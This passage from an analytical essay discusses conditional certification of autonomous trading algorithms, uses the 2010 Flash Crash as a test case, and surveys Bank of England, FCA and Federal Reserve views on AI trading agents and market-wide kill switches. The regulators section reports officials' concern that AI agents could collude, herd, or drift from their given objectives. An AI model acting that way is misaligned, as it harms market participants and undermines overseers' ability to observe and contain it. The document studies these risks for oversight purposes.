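Limits and proofs can therefore support claims about what an algorithm will do, but claims about its profits or its effect on prices must state the conditions they depend on. The price path $P^\pi$ depends on the algorithm, the size of its orders and the other traders in the market, so evidence gathered with one combination may not hold for another. On this argument, a certificate for an autonomous trading agent should name the algorithm, a maximum order size and a set of rival traders, and it should lapse when any of them changes.

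European rules already require a firm to retest an algorithm after altering it. They cover size less directly, through preset limits. They don't cover changes in rivals, because they count only changes to the firm's own systems or market access as material.

An approval can become out of date even if the firm changes nothing. In the earlier example of a strategy with a 10-basis-point edge, a 500,000-dollar order has an edge of 5.5 basis points after market impact. If the stock's daily volume halves, the edge on the same order falls to 3.7 basis points. A certificate should therefore state the maximum size as a percentage of trading volume rather than in dollars.

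The condition on rivals is harder to enforce, because exchange data are anonymous and the firm may not know that a rival has arrived. The firm could track its own costs instead. Suppose its orders cost 20 basis points on average when the regulator approves the algorithm, and new rivals raise the cost to 30. If each order takes half an hour and price noise is the same as in the earlier example, the firm needs about 120 orders to detect the increase, which takes nearly six months at one order a day.

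A firm that chooses its own simulated rivals can test the algorithm against ten groups and submit only the result for the easiest, which is another form of overfitting. A regulator could choose the rivals and keep them secret, but it would need a better idea of how real traders behave than most simulators provide. Certifying a single algorithm also doesn't solve the problem of the 67th fund, because the regulator has to know how many similar algorithms it has already approved.

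### Testing the argument on 2010

The Flash Crash gives some support to conditional certificates. A certificate for the method the fund used for its previous large sale would not have covered the volume rule it used on 6 May. The depth of buy orders in the E-mini had also fallen by more than half since early morning, so a certificate that lapsed at half the tested depth would have expired before the sale began.

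But that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. To judge whether it is useful, one would have to count the days when depth halved and nothing happened. A condition on size would not have helped, since the sale was a small part of the day's trading.

The comparison with autonomous agents is weaker still. The sell program used a one-line formula and did not learn, so anyone could have predicted its orders from the volume figures. There is also no good evidence that its rivals had changed. The same high-frequency traders were active as earlier in the week, and they seem to have traded as usual. The episode supports a condition on market depth far more than one on rivals. It is also uncertain how much of the crash a better program would have prevented, because other sellers did most of the selling before the low.

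A certificate that depends on market conditions could make a crash worse. If a thousand algorithms had to stop when depth halved, the buyers among them would leave along with the sellers, as many buyers of individual shares did on 6 May. A safer rule might let an algorithm with a lapsed certificate reduce its existing positions but not open new ones. Even this rule would stop market makers from buying shares that others want to sell.

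### Regulators on AI agents

Officials who worry about AI agents in markets mostly worry that many of them will act alike. According to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that firms had not yet used advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. The Bank was already running simulations to find out whether such agents would amplify a sell-off by herding.

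St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an interest in that answer. Legal 500 reports that in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The survey covers financial services generally, and its respondents may not be typical.

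Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. She concluded that regulators must ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

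In his 2024 speech, Hall argued that trading models could behave alike because, once firms agree on the best way to build one, nobody has a financial incentive to fund a different one. He called this an intuition and allowed that a market of neural networks might be as varied as one of people. In the ECB's simulated fund, identical copies of one language model made different choices when the right choice was unclear, which supports some caution about his argument. In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A few days later, Michael Barr, a governor of America's Federal Reserve, also warned of herding and collusion, CNA reported in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

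Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance may be needed. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read this as a possible shift after years of officials calling the existing rules sufficient. The FCA's position in October was more cautious. Breeden listed options for research but did not announce any rules. One option was to build public goals, such as market stability, into agents' objectives. Another was a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

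Existing halts respond to a fall in prices, whatever caused it. A halt aimed at faulty models would need someone to identify the fault while prices were falling, and after the flash crash of May 2010 regulators took almost five months to publish their findings. Traders also adapt to the halt itself. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Both limits were reached on the first trading day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system that night. Once prices had fallen 5 per cent, a further 2 points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry. American thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020 the first halted trading on four days, and the second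 was never reached.
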